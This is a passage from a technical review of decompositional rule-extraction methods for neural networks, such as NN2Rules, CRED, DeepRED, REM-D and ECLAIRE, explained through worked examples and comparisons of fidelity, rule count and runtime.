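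Towell and Shavlik limited their claims to networks built from prior knowledge. They said that networks that start out randomly configured, as most do, violate the method's assumptions. They hoped that new training methods that favor grouped weights would let the method work on more networks.

### Deriving the tomato rules

A ReLU unit is harder to treat as a switch, because its activation can be any positive number. If a unit outputs 1 for some inputs and 3 for others, the next layer may respond only to the 3, and a rule that records only "on" loses the difference. Since a ReLU unit returns either 0 or its total z, the network's possible inputs divide into regions, and within each region the unit's activation is a linear function of those inputs. Lal and Mithal's NN2Rules preserves the difference by finding these regions and recording a formula as well as a condition for each.

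The tomato network shows how this works. Its first hidden unit is:

n1 = ReLU(4x1 + x2 + y1 + 2y2 + 2y3 − 5)

A tomato has exactly one colour and one size, so x1 + x2 = 1 and y1 + y2 + y3 = 1. Replacing x2 with 1 − x1 turns the colour terms 4x1 + x2 into 3x1 + 1. Replacing y1 with 1 − y2 − y3 turns the size terms y1 + 2y2 + 2y3 into 1 + y2 + y3. The constants add up to 1 + 1 − 5 = −3, so:

n1 = ReLU(3x1 + y2 + y3 − 3)

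The same substitutions in the second hidden unit give x1 + 2 for colour and 2 + y2 + y3 for size. The constants add up to 2 + 2 − 5 = −1, so:

n2 = ReLU(x1 + y2 + y3 − 1)

The sum y2 + y3 is 1 if the tomato is medium or big and 0 if it is small. For a red tomato, x1 is 1, and both units reduce to ReLU(y2 + y3), which is simply y2 + y3. For a yellow tomato, x1 is 0. The total for n1 is then at most 1 − 3 = −2 and the total for n2 is at most 1 − 1 = 0, so ReLU returns 0 for both. The output unit's total is therefore:

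n1 + n2 − 1 = 2(y2 + y3) − 1 for a red tomato, and −1 for a yellow one

The network answers "ripe" when this total is at least 0. The total is always below 0 for yellow tomatoes. For red ones, it is 1 if the tomato is medium or big and −1 if it is small. So the network answers "ripe" exactly when the tomato is red and not small. Deriving this rule did not require running the network on any examples.

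### The general procedure

NN2Rules automates this derivation with two routines. The first, LinRule, handles units that receive the network's inputs directly. It is a subset search adapted to features that take exactly one value each. LinRule groups the weights by feature, subtracts the smallest weight in each group from every weight in that group, and adds that amount to the bias. For n1, the colour weights of 4 and 1 become 3 for red and 0 for yellow. The size weights of 1, 2 and 2 become 0 for small, 1 for medium and 1 for big. The bias rises from −5 to −3, as in the substitution above.

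LinRule then looks for combinations, with at most one value per feature, whose weights add up to more than 3. Red alone gives 3, which isn't enough. Red with either medium or big gives 4, so these are the two conditions that make n1 active. A second search with the signs reversed finds the conditions that make it inactive. LinRule attaches the formula 3x1 + y2 + y3 − 3 to the active conditions and 0 to the inactive ones.

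The second routine, NeuronRule, handles the later layers. It combines the conditions of the units that feed into a unit, adds up their formulas using that unit's weights, and runs LinRule on the result. Where n1 and n2 are both active, the output unit's total is:

(3x1 + y2 + y3 − 3) + (x1 + y2 + y3 − 1) − 1 = 4x1 + 2y2 + 2y3 − 5

For a medium or big red tomato, the total is 4 + 2 − 5 = 1, so the rule predicts "ripe". When both units are inactive, the total is −1. In a deeper network, NeuronRule would pass the conditions and formulas on to the next layer and repeat the process.

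To keep the combining step manageable, every rule must mention the features in a fixed order without skipping any. With colour first and size second, a rule may mention colour alone or both features, but never size alone. Two rules are compatible only if the shorter one matches the beginning of the longer one, in which case the longer one is their combination. The disadvantage is that a simple rule may have to be split into several. If a network rejected all small tomatoes, NN2Rules would have to write one rule for small red tomatoes and another for small yellow ones. Lal and Mithal acknowledge this problem. Because of it, a long list of rules from NN2Rules doesn't always reflect a complicated network.

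The most restrictive assumption is that every input feature is categorical and takes exactly one value, which the derivation needs because its substitutions use x1 + x2 = 1. Lal and Mithal suggest sorting numerical features into ranges, such as low, medium and high income. The rules are then exact for a network trained on those ranges. If a network is trained on the raw numbers, its output can change within a range, and no rule about the whole range could describe that change.

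NN2Rules also assumes a feedforward network with two possible answers and a sigmoid output unit. The hidden units can be ReLU or sigmoid, but the method treats sigmoid units as approximately on or off, so it is exact only when the hidden units are ReLU.

### Testing NN2Rules

Lal and Mithal tested NN2Rules on four public datasets. The tasks were to predict whether a person earns over $50,000 a year, whether a woman uses contraception, whether a nursery school admits a child, and whether a car is acceptable to buyers. The networks were small, with six units in the first hidden layer and three in the second.

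The researchers extracted rules for the positive answer only, so any input that matches no rule gets the negative answer. The full list contains every extracted rule, and a pruned list leaves out those that no training example satisfies. For comparison, they used a simplified TREPAN that fits its tree to the network's answers on the training data and generates no further inputs. The last two columns of the table give fidelity on the test cases that the network got wrong.

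| Dataset | Possible inputs | Rules, full list | Rules, pruned list | Fidelity, pruned list | Fidelity, TREPAN | On network's errors, pruned list | On network's errors, TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 94.9% | 98.2% | 85.5% |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.6% | 93.3% | 90.4% |
| Nursery | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 98.4% | 53.1% | 87.5% |
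| Cars | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 95.1% | 53.8% | 38.5% |

The full list had 100% fidelity on all four datasets, reproducing even the network's errors, as the method's design requires. However, the full list for the income network has 12,802 rules, even though the network has only nine hidden units. Listing the 1,793 distinct positive cases in the training data would take far fewer lines, but that list would cover no other inputs.

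On the income data, pruning removed about 96% of the rules and reduced fidelity by less than one percentage point, but 553 rules are still more than most people will read. Lal and Mithal also found that the few rules covering the most training examples account for most of the fidelity.

The pruned list was more faithful than TREPAN on three of the four datasets, but on nursery the difference was only 0.1 points. The comparison also favours NN2Rules because the simplified TREPAN lacks the generated inputs that helped the full method on several of Craven's problems. Lal and Mithal do not report how large the simplified TREPAN's trees were.

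On the contraception data, the pruned list was slightly more accurate than the network (65.4% against 64.7%). As Zhou's argument implies, the list gains accuracy whenever it does not copy one of the network's mistakes.

This matters most to people who want to know why a network makes errors. Lal and Mithal argue that pedagogical methods are poorly suited to explaining errors, because they learn from the training data, and errors often arise where those data are sparse or misleading. The income results support this argument. The Cars scores are weak evidence either way, because the percentages are consistent with a test set containing only 13 network errors, of which the pruned list reproduced seven and TREPAN five.

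The nursery results suggest the opposite. The percentages are consistent with 32 network errors, of which TREPAN reproduced 28 and the pruned list only 17. Pruning had removed 38 of the 280 rules because no training example satisfied them. The pruned list can differ from the network only by outputting "no" where the network outputs "yes", so the 15 errors it missed must be cases where the network wrongly admitted a child under one of the deleted rules. Pruning by training data therefore removed the rules that covered almost half of the network's mistakes. Those 38 rules may be more useful for finding faults in this network than the 242 that remain.

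## Building rules from hidden-layer activations

Subset search, the M-of-N method and NN2Rules all work from the weights. A second group of decompositional methods uses the hidden units' outputs instead. The analyst runs data through the network, records each hidden unit's activation, and fits decision trees to the recorded values. The analyst needs access to these activations but doesn't need to know how each unit computes its output.

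### CRED: one hidden layer

Sato and Tsukimoto's CRED (2001), short for Continuous/discrete Rule Extractor via Decision tree induction, handles networks with one hidden layer. Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen (2016), in *DeepRED*, describe it in some detail because their own method extends it. CRED has three steps:

1. Fit a tree that predicts the network's answer from the hidden activations. Each test compares one activation with a threshold, for example h2 > 0.5. Read the tree as a set of rules.
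2. For each condition on a hidden unit in those rules, fit another tree that predicts from the network's inputs whether the condition holds.
3. Replace the conditions on hidden units with the rules from the second set of trees, so that only inputs remain.

On the tomato network, both hidden units output 1 for the two ripe tomatoes and 0 for the other four. The first tree therefore needs only one test, n1 > 0.5. The second tree predicts from colour and size whether n1 > 0.5 holds. Given all six tomatoes, it produces the correct rule, that the tomato must be red and not small.

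Fitting the thresholds to data helps with units that are only partly on. The hidden unit with z = 3P + 2Q + 2R − 2S − 3.5 caused trouble for subset search because the output unit's total was 4h − 3, so the network's output was "yes" only when the activation h was above 0.75. Across all sixteen inputs, h is 0.82 or more for "yes" outputs and 0.62 or less for "no" outputs. If a tree learner trained on these inputs puts the threshold halfway, at 0.72, the second tree can describe h > 0.72 exactly as P together with at least two of Q, R and "not S". The resulting rules match the network on all sixteen inputs.

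El Mekkaoui and colleagues write that decompositional methods assume hidden activations are discrete after training. CRED doesn't need that assumption, because it looks for useful thresholds in whatever values the units produce. The threshold is still an estimate. The tree's cut-off is 0.72, while the network's real cut-off is 0.75. No combination of four yes/no inputs falls between the two, but continuous inputs could, and the rules would get those cases wrong.

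### Replacing one condition at a time

The third step is called term-wise substitution, a term being a single condition in a premise. In the example that Zilke and colleagues use, CRED's first tree gives this rule:

IF h2 > 0.5 AND h1 ≤ 0.6 THEN class 1

The network's inputs include a number x and a category t with values a, b and c. The second tree for h2 > 0.5 yields three rules. The condition holds if x > 0.5, if x ≤ 0.5 and t = a, or if x ≤ 0.5 and t = b.

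Suppose the tree for h1 ≤ 0.6 yields two rules: x > 0.7, or x ≤ 0.7 and t = b. Both hidden conditions must hold, so the method has to pair every rule for the first condition with every rule for the second.

| Way to get h2 > 0.5 | Way to get h1 ≤ 0.6 | Combined premise |
|---|---|---|
| x > 0.5 | x > 0.7 | x > 0.7 |
| x > 0.5 | x ≤ 0.7, t = b | 0.5 < x ≤ 0.7, t = b |
| x ≤ 0.5, t = a | x > 0.7 | contradiction |
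| x ≤ 0.5, t = a | x ≤ 0.7, t = b | contradiction |
| x ≤ 0.5, t = b | x > 0.7 | contradiction |
| x ≤ 0.5, t = b | x ≤ 0.7, t = b | x ≤ 0.5, t = b |

Three of the six combinations are contradictory and are removed. Two of the remaining three contain a redundant condition, since any x above 0.7 is also above 0.5, and any x up to 0.5 is also below 0.7. A person would notice that the second and last premises can be merged into "x ≤ 0.7 and t = b". Deleting contradictions and redundant conditions doesn't merge them, so the list has one more rule than it needs.

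### DeepRED: many hidden layers

DeepRED extends this procedure to any number of hidden layers. It deals with one class at a time and starts from a trivial rule, that the network predicts the class when the output unit for that class is above 0.5. It then works backwards through the layers:

1. Collect the distinct conditions that the current rules place on a layer.
2. For each condition, mark every training example as satisfying it or not.
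3. Record the activations of the layer below on the same examples, and use C4.5 to fit a tree that predicts the marks from them.
4. Take the conditions in the new trees and repeat, until the conditions are about the network's inputs.

DeepRED now has a set of rules for each pair of neighbouring layers. It merges them by substitution, beginning at the output, and removes contradictions and redundant conditions after each merge.

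Zilke and colleagues tested DeepRED on a network they built by hand to compute parity, meaning whether an odd number of its eight binary inputs are 1. This problem is very hard for a tree learner that sees only inputs and answers, because knowing seven of the eight inputs reveals nothing about the answer. They gave DeepRED 150 of the 256 possible input combinations and, as a pedagogical baseline, ran C4.5 on the same combinations, labelled with the network's answers. The baseline never did better than guessing on the remaining 106 combinations, while DeepRED's best rules matched the network on all of them.

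A smaller case shows how this is possible. Zilke and colleagues say that four examples can be enough when there are four inputs: 0011, 1101, 1000 and 0110. A network could first compute whether x1 and x2 differ, then whether x3 and x4 differ, and finally whether those two results differ. The four examples contain every combination of x1 and x2, every combination of x3 and x4, and every combination of the two results. They therefore cover every case for each part of the network, although twelve of the sixteen possible inputs never appear. A method that uses only the final answers cannot detect that the problem splits up like this.

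This is the best argument for recording activations, but it depends on the hidden layers dividing the problem into easier parts. Zilke and colleagues designed the parity network, and a trained network may be less orderly. On an artificial dataset whose underlying rules suit a decision tree, the baseline was more faithful than DeepRED and used fewer conditions. The researchers had expected DeepRED to lose on such problems, but they could not explain why using the network's inner structure led to worse results. They also did not explain why giving DeepRED more training data often lowered its fidelity on that dataset and on a letter-recognition task.

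The parity rules are also hard to read, because there are 128 of them with eight conditions each. This length comes from the choice of rule language, since rules of this form can't describe parity more briefly, whichever extraction method is used.

### How quickly the rules multiply

Term-wise substitution takes a lot of computation once premises have several conditions. Suppose a rule about the last hidden layer has three conditions, and the tree for each condition gives five rules with three conditions each. Choosing one replacement for each condition gives 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 combinations, so one rule becomes 125 rules with up to nine conditions each.

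If there is another hidden layer below, the method has to substitute again. Each of the nine conditions in a rule has five replacements, so each of the 125 rules becomes 5⁹, or 1,953,125, rules. With only two hidden layers, the total is therefore 125 × 5⁹ = 5¹², or about 244 million rules with up to 27 conditions each, before any simplification.

Many of these combinations are contradictory, and Zilke and colleagues say that deleting them saves a great deal of time and memory. But the method has to generate a combination before it can reject it. Of the 141 DeepRED runs they report, 65 failed to finish. Of those, 54 exceeded their memory limit of about 10 gigabytes, mostly while merging the rules of the first two layers.

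DeepRED keeps the numbers down in two ways. First, it limits the trees to ten levels and lets the user make a node a leaf when nearly all its examples belong to the same class or too few examples reach it. Second, it removes the least important inputs before extraction, as long as the network's accuracy stays within 5 or 10 percentage points of its original value. This technique comes from an earlier method called RxREN. Without this pruning, DeepRED could not process the network for handwritten digits.

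Removing inputs changes the network, as averaging the weights does in the M-of-N method, but Zilke and colleagues compared the final rules with the original network and found no clear overall loss of fidelity. The stronger setting, however, removed far too many inputs from the digit network.

### REM-D: the same substitution, done sooner

*REM* (Shams, Dimanov and colleagues, 2021) presents REM-D, a more efficient version of DeepRED. It replaces C4.5 with the faster C5.0 and substitutes each layer's rules as soon as they are available. DeepRED fits the trees for all the layers before merging, so it has to store every intermediate rule. It also fits trees for conditions that turn out to belong only to contradictory rules. REM-D removes those rules before moving down, which leaves fewer conditions to explain in the next layer.

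To classify an input, REM-D counts how many of each class's final rules the input satisfies and picks the class with the most.

Substituting sooner doesn't remove the worst case. If a class has x rules, each rule has up to y conditions, and each condition has up to z replacements, one substitution can create x × z^y rules. The second substitution in the example above has x = 125, y = 9 and z = 5, which gives the same 244 million rules.

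Shams and colleagues point out that the number of trees can also grow exponentially with the network's depth. A tree fitted to n examples can have up to n leaves and therefore n − 1 tests. Each test may be a new condition that needs its own tree one layer down, so the next layer can need up to n − 1 trees and the one after it up to (n − 1)². In practice, C5.0 prunes its trees enough to avoid this extreme, though Shams and colleagues accept that extraction can still be infeasible on large datasets.

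REM-D extracted a median of 137 rules, with about four conditions each, from a network that uses the activity of 1,004 genes to distinguish two types of breast cancer. The gene CDH1 appeared most often in the rules. Close to 80% of the rules that used it to identify lobular tumours set an upper limit on its activity, which agrees with earlier findings that CDH1 is less active in those tumours. This makes the rules medically plausible, but it doesn't show that the network follows them.

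### ECLAIRE: replacing a whole premise

In *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021) avoid the multiplication by replacing the entire premise of a hidden-layer rule at once. Their method, ECLAIRE (Efficient CLAuse-wIse Rule Extraction), treats the premise as a single yes/no question and fits one tree to answer it directly from the network's inputs.

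The algorithm needs a trained network with d hidden layers, N training examples (without their true labels) and a rule learner, written ψ. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues mostly use C5.0 for ψ. The lines of the algorithm do the following:

| Line | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | Start with an empty set of final rules. |
| 2 | Run all N examples through the network and record the class it predicts for each. |
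| 3 | Begin a loop over the hidden layers, from 1 to d. |
| 4 | Record the layer's activations on every example. |
| 5 | Use ψ to learn rules that predict the network's class from those activations. |
| 6 | Begin a loop over the rules just learned. Call the current rule r. |
| 7 | Take r's whole premise, p. |
| 8 | Mark each example TRUE if its activations satisfy p, and FALSE otherwise. |
| 9 | Use ψ again to learn rules that predict these marks from the network's inputs. |
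| 10 | Begin a loop over the new rules that conclude TRUE. Call the premise of the current one c. |
| 11 | Add "IF c THEN the class predicted by r" to the final rules. |
| 12–14 | Close the three loops. |
| 15 | Return the final rules. |

ECLAIRE builds one tree for a premise with three conditions, instead of three trees. If that tree gives five rules for TRUE, the original rule becomes five rules. Term-wise substitution would produce 125 if each condition had five replacements. Line 9 maps any layer directly to the inputs, so there is no second substitution. If a layer has two rules whose premises have N₁ and N₂ replacements, ECLAIRE produces N₁ + N₂ rules. In DeepRED and REM-D, a single rule whose two conditions have N₁ and N₂ replacements becomes N₁ × N₂ rules.

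Some of the reduction in rules can come from omitting detail. If three conditions each need five rules, an exact description of all three together may need as many as 125. ECLAIRE's tree has at most one leaf per training example, and usually far fewer, so it may only approximate that description.

ECLAIRE extracts each layer's rules independently, so it can process the layers in any order or all at once. It pools the rules from all d layers, which vote on each input, and an input that satisfies no rule gets a default class. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compare this with a random forest, in which many trees trained on different views of the same data vote and their mistakes partly cancel out. However, rules from different layers can disagree about the same input, so a reader can't tell from a single rule what the surrogate will predict.

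The number of rules also varies more with REM-D than with ECLAIRE. In one experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues created 1,000 examples with ten numerical features, of which only the first two affected the class. Over five rounds of cross-validation, REM-D produced 3,337 rules on average with a standard deviation of 6,281, while ECLAIRE produced 87 with a standard deviation of 16. Shams and colleagues had suggested that REM-D's counts vary because some trained networks are inherently easier to interpret than others. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, including Shams, later attributed the variation to term-wise substitution, which multiplies the effect of decision trees' sensitivity to small changes in their data.

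In the earlier example, having six replacements for each condition instead of five would give 6¹² rules after two substitutions, or about 2.2 billion, nearly nine times as many. In ECLAIRE, the same change would increase the number of rules by only a fifth. I find the arithmetic behind the second explanation convincing, but the experiment doesn't settle the matter, because ECLAIRE could also be less sensitive to differences between networks.

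### ECLAIRE's runtime bound

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues prove an upper limit on how fast ECLAIRE's runtime can grow. The theorem assumes that ψ gets its rules from a decision tree grown from the top down, as C5.0 does, and that running ψ on N examples with m features takes time of order N^p_n × m^p_m. ECLAIRE's runtime is then:

O(d × N^max(3, p_n + 1) × m^p_m)

- d is the number of hidden layers.
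- N is the number of training examples.
- m is the largest number of activations in any layer, counting the inputs as a layer.
- p_n and p_m are the powers to which N and m appear in ψ's own runtime.
- O(...) means that, for large values, the runtime grows no faster than a fixed multiple of the expression in brackets.

The proof adds up the work for one layer. Line 5 runs ψ once, and its tree has at most N leaves, so there are at most N rules to replace. For each rule, line 8 checks up to N − 1 conditions on N examples, which takes about N² steps. Line 9 runs ψ again. Adding the new rules takes about another N² steps, because there are at most N of them with at most N − 1 conditions each. The total for up to N rules is therefore:

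N × (2N² + N^p_n × m^p_m) = 2N³ + N^(p_n + 1) × m^p_m

The exponent max(3, p_n + 1) is the larger of the two powers of N, and the factor d accounts for repeating the work in every layer. For C5.0, p_n is 2 and p_m is 1, so the bound is O(d × N³ × m). Doubling the number of layers doubles the bound, and doubling the number of examples multiplies it by eight. The bound still grows quickly with the size of the dataset, but depth no longer appears in the exponent. The theorem covers only running time and does not guarantee fidelity.

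ECLAIRE's results depend heavily on the minimum number of examples that C5.0 requires before it splits a node, and the user has to tune this setting for each task. ECLAIRE also has trouble with networks that have many classes. If a network recognises 26 letters, only a small share of the examples may satisfy a rule for one letter, so line 9 has to learn from a few TRUE marks and many FALSE ones. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues believe this imbalance explains ECLAIRE's weak results on letter recognition.

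### Where the errors come in

Building each tree in these methods is a small pedagogical extraction. The tree learns from examples, as PedC5.0 does, but predicts a condition on hidden units instead of the network's final answer. Lal and Mithal describe CRED as using both the trained network and the training data, so it shares the familiar weakness of methods that depend on data.

Suppose again that the training data include every kind of tomato except small red ones. CRED's first tree still finds the test n1 > 0.5. In the data for its second tree, n1 is above 0.5 for both red tomatoes and for none of the yellow ones, so the tree stops at "colour = red". The final rule is "IF colour = red THEN ripe", the same mistake the black-box tree made with the same data. Access to the hidden units didn't help, because nobody recorded their activations for a small red tomato. NN2Rules gets this case right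 because it works from the weights.

The trees could also learn from generated inputs, as TREPAN's tree does, because the network produces activations for any input. Zilke and colleagues mention choosing or sampling better examples as future work.

The errors can also compound, and the risk grows with each substitution. In a network with two hidden layers, a rule that goes through both substitutions in the growth example depends on one fitted tree for the original rule, three for its conditions and nine for the conditions below those, or thirteen in all. If each tree is right on 95% of inputs and the errors are independent, all thirteen are right on only about 51% of inputs (0.95¹³). The final fidelity would usually be higher, because a wrong condition makes no difference when another condition in the premise has already failed, and trees often make mistakes on the same inputs.

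Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues expected ECLAIRE to do better than DeepRED and REM-D because it avoids "nesting multiple sequential approximations". Each of its final rules depends on just two fitted trees, however deep the network is. Under the same assumptions, both trees are right on about 90% of inputs. This comparison somewhat overstates ECLAIRE's advantage, because a whole premise is harder to describe than a single condition, so a tree that describes one may well be less accurate.

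A variant called ECLAIRE* adds the network's inputs to the list of layers in line 3. For that layer, line 5 learns rules that map the inputs to the network's answers, as PedC5.0 does. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call the variant eclectic. On letter recognition, it was more faithful than standard ECLAIRE.

Another option is to skip the substitution and keep a separate small tree for each hidden layer, as *Exploring layerwise decision making in DNNs* (2022) does, with heatmaps showing which parts of the input matter to it. According to the paper, DeepRED requires too much computation for tasks with many input features, such as image classification. Shams and colleagues acknowledge that rules about single pixels would probably mean little to a reader anyway, and suggest extracting rules about image patches or recognisable concepts instead. Similarly, *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning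 with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) recommends starting from the features in an intermediate layer. The rules then explain only the part of the network above that layer, and the reader needs some other way to find out what the features represent.

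## What must be redone when the architecture changes

Each step a decompositional method takes to derive rules relies on some property of the network's parts. Subset search turns a hidden unit into a logical test, which makes sense only if the unit is close to on or off. NN2Rules adds up the formulas of one layer to get the total inputs of the next, which works because a ReLU unit returns either 0 or its total input. If a new architecture lacks one of these properties, the step that relies on it needs a new justification or a replacement.

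Lal and Mithal's review also covers Tsukimoto's method, which builds a truth table for each unit, and FERNN, which trains the network so that unimportant links get small weights and then removes those links.

| Property of the network | Methods that need it | Step that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units close to on or off | Subset search, KT, Tsukimoto's method, M-of-N | Treating each unit as a logical test |
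| Piecewise linear hidden units | NN2Rules, for exact rules | Adding one layer's formulas to get the next layer's totals |
| One hidden layer | CRED | Getting from hidden units to inputs in a single substitution |
| Yes/no or categorical inputs | Subset search, KT, Tsukimoto's method, M-of-N, NN2Rules | Listing or counting combinations of input values |
| Special training | M-of-N, FERNN | Grouping similar weights (M-of-N), removing weak links (FERNN) |

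Later work can lift these restrictions. DeepRED removed the limit of one hidden layer by repeating CRED's procedure at every layer. Lal and Mithal developed NN2Rules because ReLU had become the most popular activation function after 2011, while existing decompositional methods assumed on/off units. They count DeepRED among those methods. This seems too strict, because DeepRED, like CRED, sets its thresholds by fitting decision trees. Only its starting rule, about the output unit, assumes a particular range of values.

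### Giving the tomato network sigmoid units

Suppose the tomato network has sigmoid hidden units instead of ReLU ones. The weights stay the same, but both hidden biases are now −5.2 and the output bias is −0.85:

n1 = sigmoid(4x1 + x2 + y1 + 2y2 + 2y3 − 5.2)

n2 = sigmoid(3x1 + 2x2 + 2y1 + 3y2 + 3y3 − 5.2)

output = sigmoid(n1 + n2 − 0.85)

The last two columns show the output unit's true total and its total when each hidden unit is treated as either on or off. A total of at least 0 means "ripe".

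| Tomato | Total for n1 | Total for n2 | n1 | n2 | True output total | On/off reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red, small | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 (ripe) | −0.85 (not ripe) |
| red, medium or big | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.53 (ripe) | 1.15 (ripe) |
| yellow, small | −3.2 | −1.2 | 0.04 | 0.23 | −0.58 (not ripe) | −0.85 (not ripe) |
| yellow, medium or big | −2.2 | −0.2 | 0.10 | 0.45 | −0.30 (not ripe) | −0.85 (not ripe) |

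The new network classifies every red tomato as ripe. The on/off reading still gives the old rule, that a ripe tomato must be red and not small, so it misclassifies small red tomatoes. For a small red tomato, both hidden units are slightly less than half on, so the reading counts them as off, but together they push the output unit over its threshold. NN2Rules would give the same wrong rule because it also treats sigmoid units as on or off.

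The query procedure needs no change. Six queries give the six new answers, and a tree learner finds that colour alone separates them.

The analyst could repair the derivation by replacing the sigmoid with a function that the method can handle, such as one with three straight pieces that returns 0 when z is below −2, 1 when z is above 2, and 0.5 + z/4 in between. This function gives 0.45 for both units on a small red tomato and leads to the right answer on all six inputs. LinRule would still need rewriting, because it divides conditions into active and inactive and this unit has three cases. The analyst would also have to check the approximation. On a small red tomato the output total is only 0.05 above the threshold, while the three-piece function is off by about 0.12 when z is 2 or −2, so the agreement here is partly luck.

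Holena (2005) shows in *Extraction of Fuzzy Logic Rules from Data* that this kind of repair works in principle for any feedforward network with continuous activation functions. A piecewise linear function with enough pieces can approximate the network as closely as desired. If the function's coefficients are fractions, it corresponds exactly to a formula in a fuzzy logic, where statements can be partly true. However, some steps of the resulting algorithm have doubly exponential complexity, so Holena concludes that the algorithm is not practical without simplification.

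### How much a method needs to know

Methods that read the weights depend most on the architecture, but to different degrees. Thrun's validity interval analysis, for example, isn't limited to one activation function. For any red tomato in the new network, the totals for n1 and n2 are at least −0.2, so both activations are at least 0.45 and the output total is at least 0.05. For any yellow tomato, the activations are at most 0.10 and 0.45, so the output total is at most −0.30. This proves that red tomatoes are ripe and yellow ones are not, without treating any unit as simply on or off.

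Methods that fit trees to recorded activations need only the values each layer produces. On the new network, n1 is at least 0.45 for red tomatoes and at most 0.10 for yellow ones. CRED's first tree would put a threshold between those values, and its second tree would use colour to predict which side of the threshold a tomato is on. The other unit, n2, can't separate the answers because it is 0.45 for both a small red tomato and a medium yellow one, and the tree learner identifies this from the recorded values.

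Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues say ECLAIRE can be applied to arbitrary deep networks. The algorithm could plausibly run on any of them, since it treats each layer as a list of numbers. But they tested it only on multilayer perceptrons, which are feedforward networks whose neighbouring layers are fully connected, and left recurrent networks to future work, so their results don't show whether ECLAIRE's rules would be faithful or short on other architectures. A convolutional layer with 16 filters, for instance, can produce 12,544 activations for a single 28-by-28 image, far more than any hidden layer in their experiments.

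Methods that use only the network's answers depend least on its architecture, but some methods labelled pedagogical use more than the answers. Lal and Mithal put HypInv in the pedagogical group, although it follows the network's gradients to find the boundary between two answers, so it needs a network with usable gradients and access to them. They also include RxREN, although it applies to networks with a single hidden layer. Because the label doesn't show what access a method requires, someone choosing a method should check.

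### Convolutional networks

Convolutional networks are a harder case. They apply the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position in an image. Each position has its own unit, which receives only the surrounding patch of the image, and the units that share a filter form a feature map. Pooling layers then shrink the maps, for example by keeping only the largest value in each small block. On a 28-by-28 image, one filter can have 784 units, so a method that extracts rules for each unit would describe the same filter 784 times.

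Several recent decompositional methods do not cover convolutional networks. For example, *xDNN(ASP)* (2026), which translates a trained network into a logic program, reports better results than ECLAIRE, DeepRED and REM-D in several respects, but leaves convolutional networks to future work.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, deal with the repetition by writing one M-of-N rule for each feature map:

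1. For each unit in the map, find the threshold that tells most about the network's final answer. Keep only the unit with the most informative threshold. The rule will predict when this unit exceeds it.
2. For each input to that unit, find the threshold that tells most about whether the unit exceeds its own. Negate the condition if the input's weight is negative.
3. Sort the conditions by the size of their weights.
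4. Try every rule of the form "at least M of the first N conditions" and keep the one with the lowest loss.

A unit with 25 inputs has more than 33 million possible sets of conditions, but sorting leaves only 325 combinations of M and N to search. The best rule is certain to be among them if the inputs can take every combination of values. The search may miss it for images, because neighbouring pixels are usually correlated.

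The loss balances error against complexity:

L(R) = E(R) + β × C(R)

E(R) is the share of test inputs on which the rule and the unit disagree. The user sets β. To calculate C(R), the method counts the conditions needed to write the rule in plain AND/OR form, takes the logarithm, and divides by the highest possible value. For example, "at least 3 of 4" becomes four rules with three conditions each, for a total of 12 conditions.

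Odense and d'Avila Garcez illustrate the trade-off between complexity and error with a filter covering 5-by-5 patches in pictures of clothing. With no penalty for complexity, the best rule was "at least 5 of 13", which takes 6,435 conditions when written out and has a complexity of about 0.49. A mild penalty gave "at least 3 of 4", with a complexity of 0.14 and 1.7 times the error. A heavy penalty left one condition, with about five times the original error.

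They then compared the layers of three networks that recognise handwritten digits. Each had two convolutional layers, a layer of 128 linear units, and a softmax layer, which gives a probability for each digit. They extracted rules for one layer at a time, using the true values of the layer below, so errors could not build up. Two of the networks differed only in their activation function. One used ReLU and the other used tanh, which is shaped like the sigmoid but ranges from −1 to 1.

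The lowest achievable error in each layer was about the same for both networks. The rules for the tanh network could be much simpler before the error rose, possibly because tanh levels off at both ends and so leaves fewer inputs that matter slightly. In both networks, the 128-unit layer was the hardest to describe, and only the final layer had rules that were accurate and simple enough to be useful. Rules for the final layer also did well on two other image sets:

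| Images | Complexity, no penalty | Agreement, no penalty | Complexity, β = 0.1 | Agreement, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.03 | 100% | 0.024 | 99.9% |
| Digits | 0.70 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 98.7% |
| Clothing | 0.28 | 99.3% | 0.06 | 98.8% |

These percentages are less impressive than they look. A rule that predicts whether the network chose a particular digit would be right about 90% of the time if it always predicted no. If each of ten rules is right on 98.7% of images and their errors are independent, all ten are right on only about 88% of images.

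The third network was an autoencoder, whose first three layers learned from unlabelled images before the softmax layer was trained on top. Its inner layers were generally easier to describe, but no rule, however complex, was accurate for its softmax layer. This contradicts the paper's abstract, which includes autoencoders among the networks with highly explainable final layers. It also means that a change in training can determine whether extraction works, even when the architecture stays nearly the same.

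In another test, Odense and d'Avila Garcez replaced the digit network's output layer with the most complex rules. On 1,000 images that an attack algorithm had altered to mislead the network, the rules classified 376 correctly, while the network classified none correctly. The researchers see this as a possible defence, but it is also a reason for caution about using the rules to explain the network, because the two disagreed on at least 37.6% of those images.

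They conclude that extracting rules from every layer may be impossible as a general way to explain a network. This could be partly because their search missed better rules. On a small network for rating cars, an exhaustive method called CORELS found first-layer rules that were about three percentage points more accurate at similar complexity. But CORELS ran out of memory on a promoter network with only 25 hidden units, so it can't find the best rules for a large network.

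Other researchers use the filters as the terms in the rules. NeSyFOLD, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes it, runs the training images through the network and records which filters in the last convolutional layer are active for each image. A rule learner then derives rules from this table of ones and zeros. A typical rule classifies an image as a bedroom if the network detects a bed and a pillow but no sink. The review argues that convolutional networks suit this approach because individual filters tend to detect local visual concepts.

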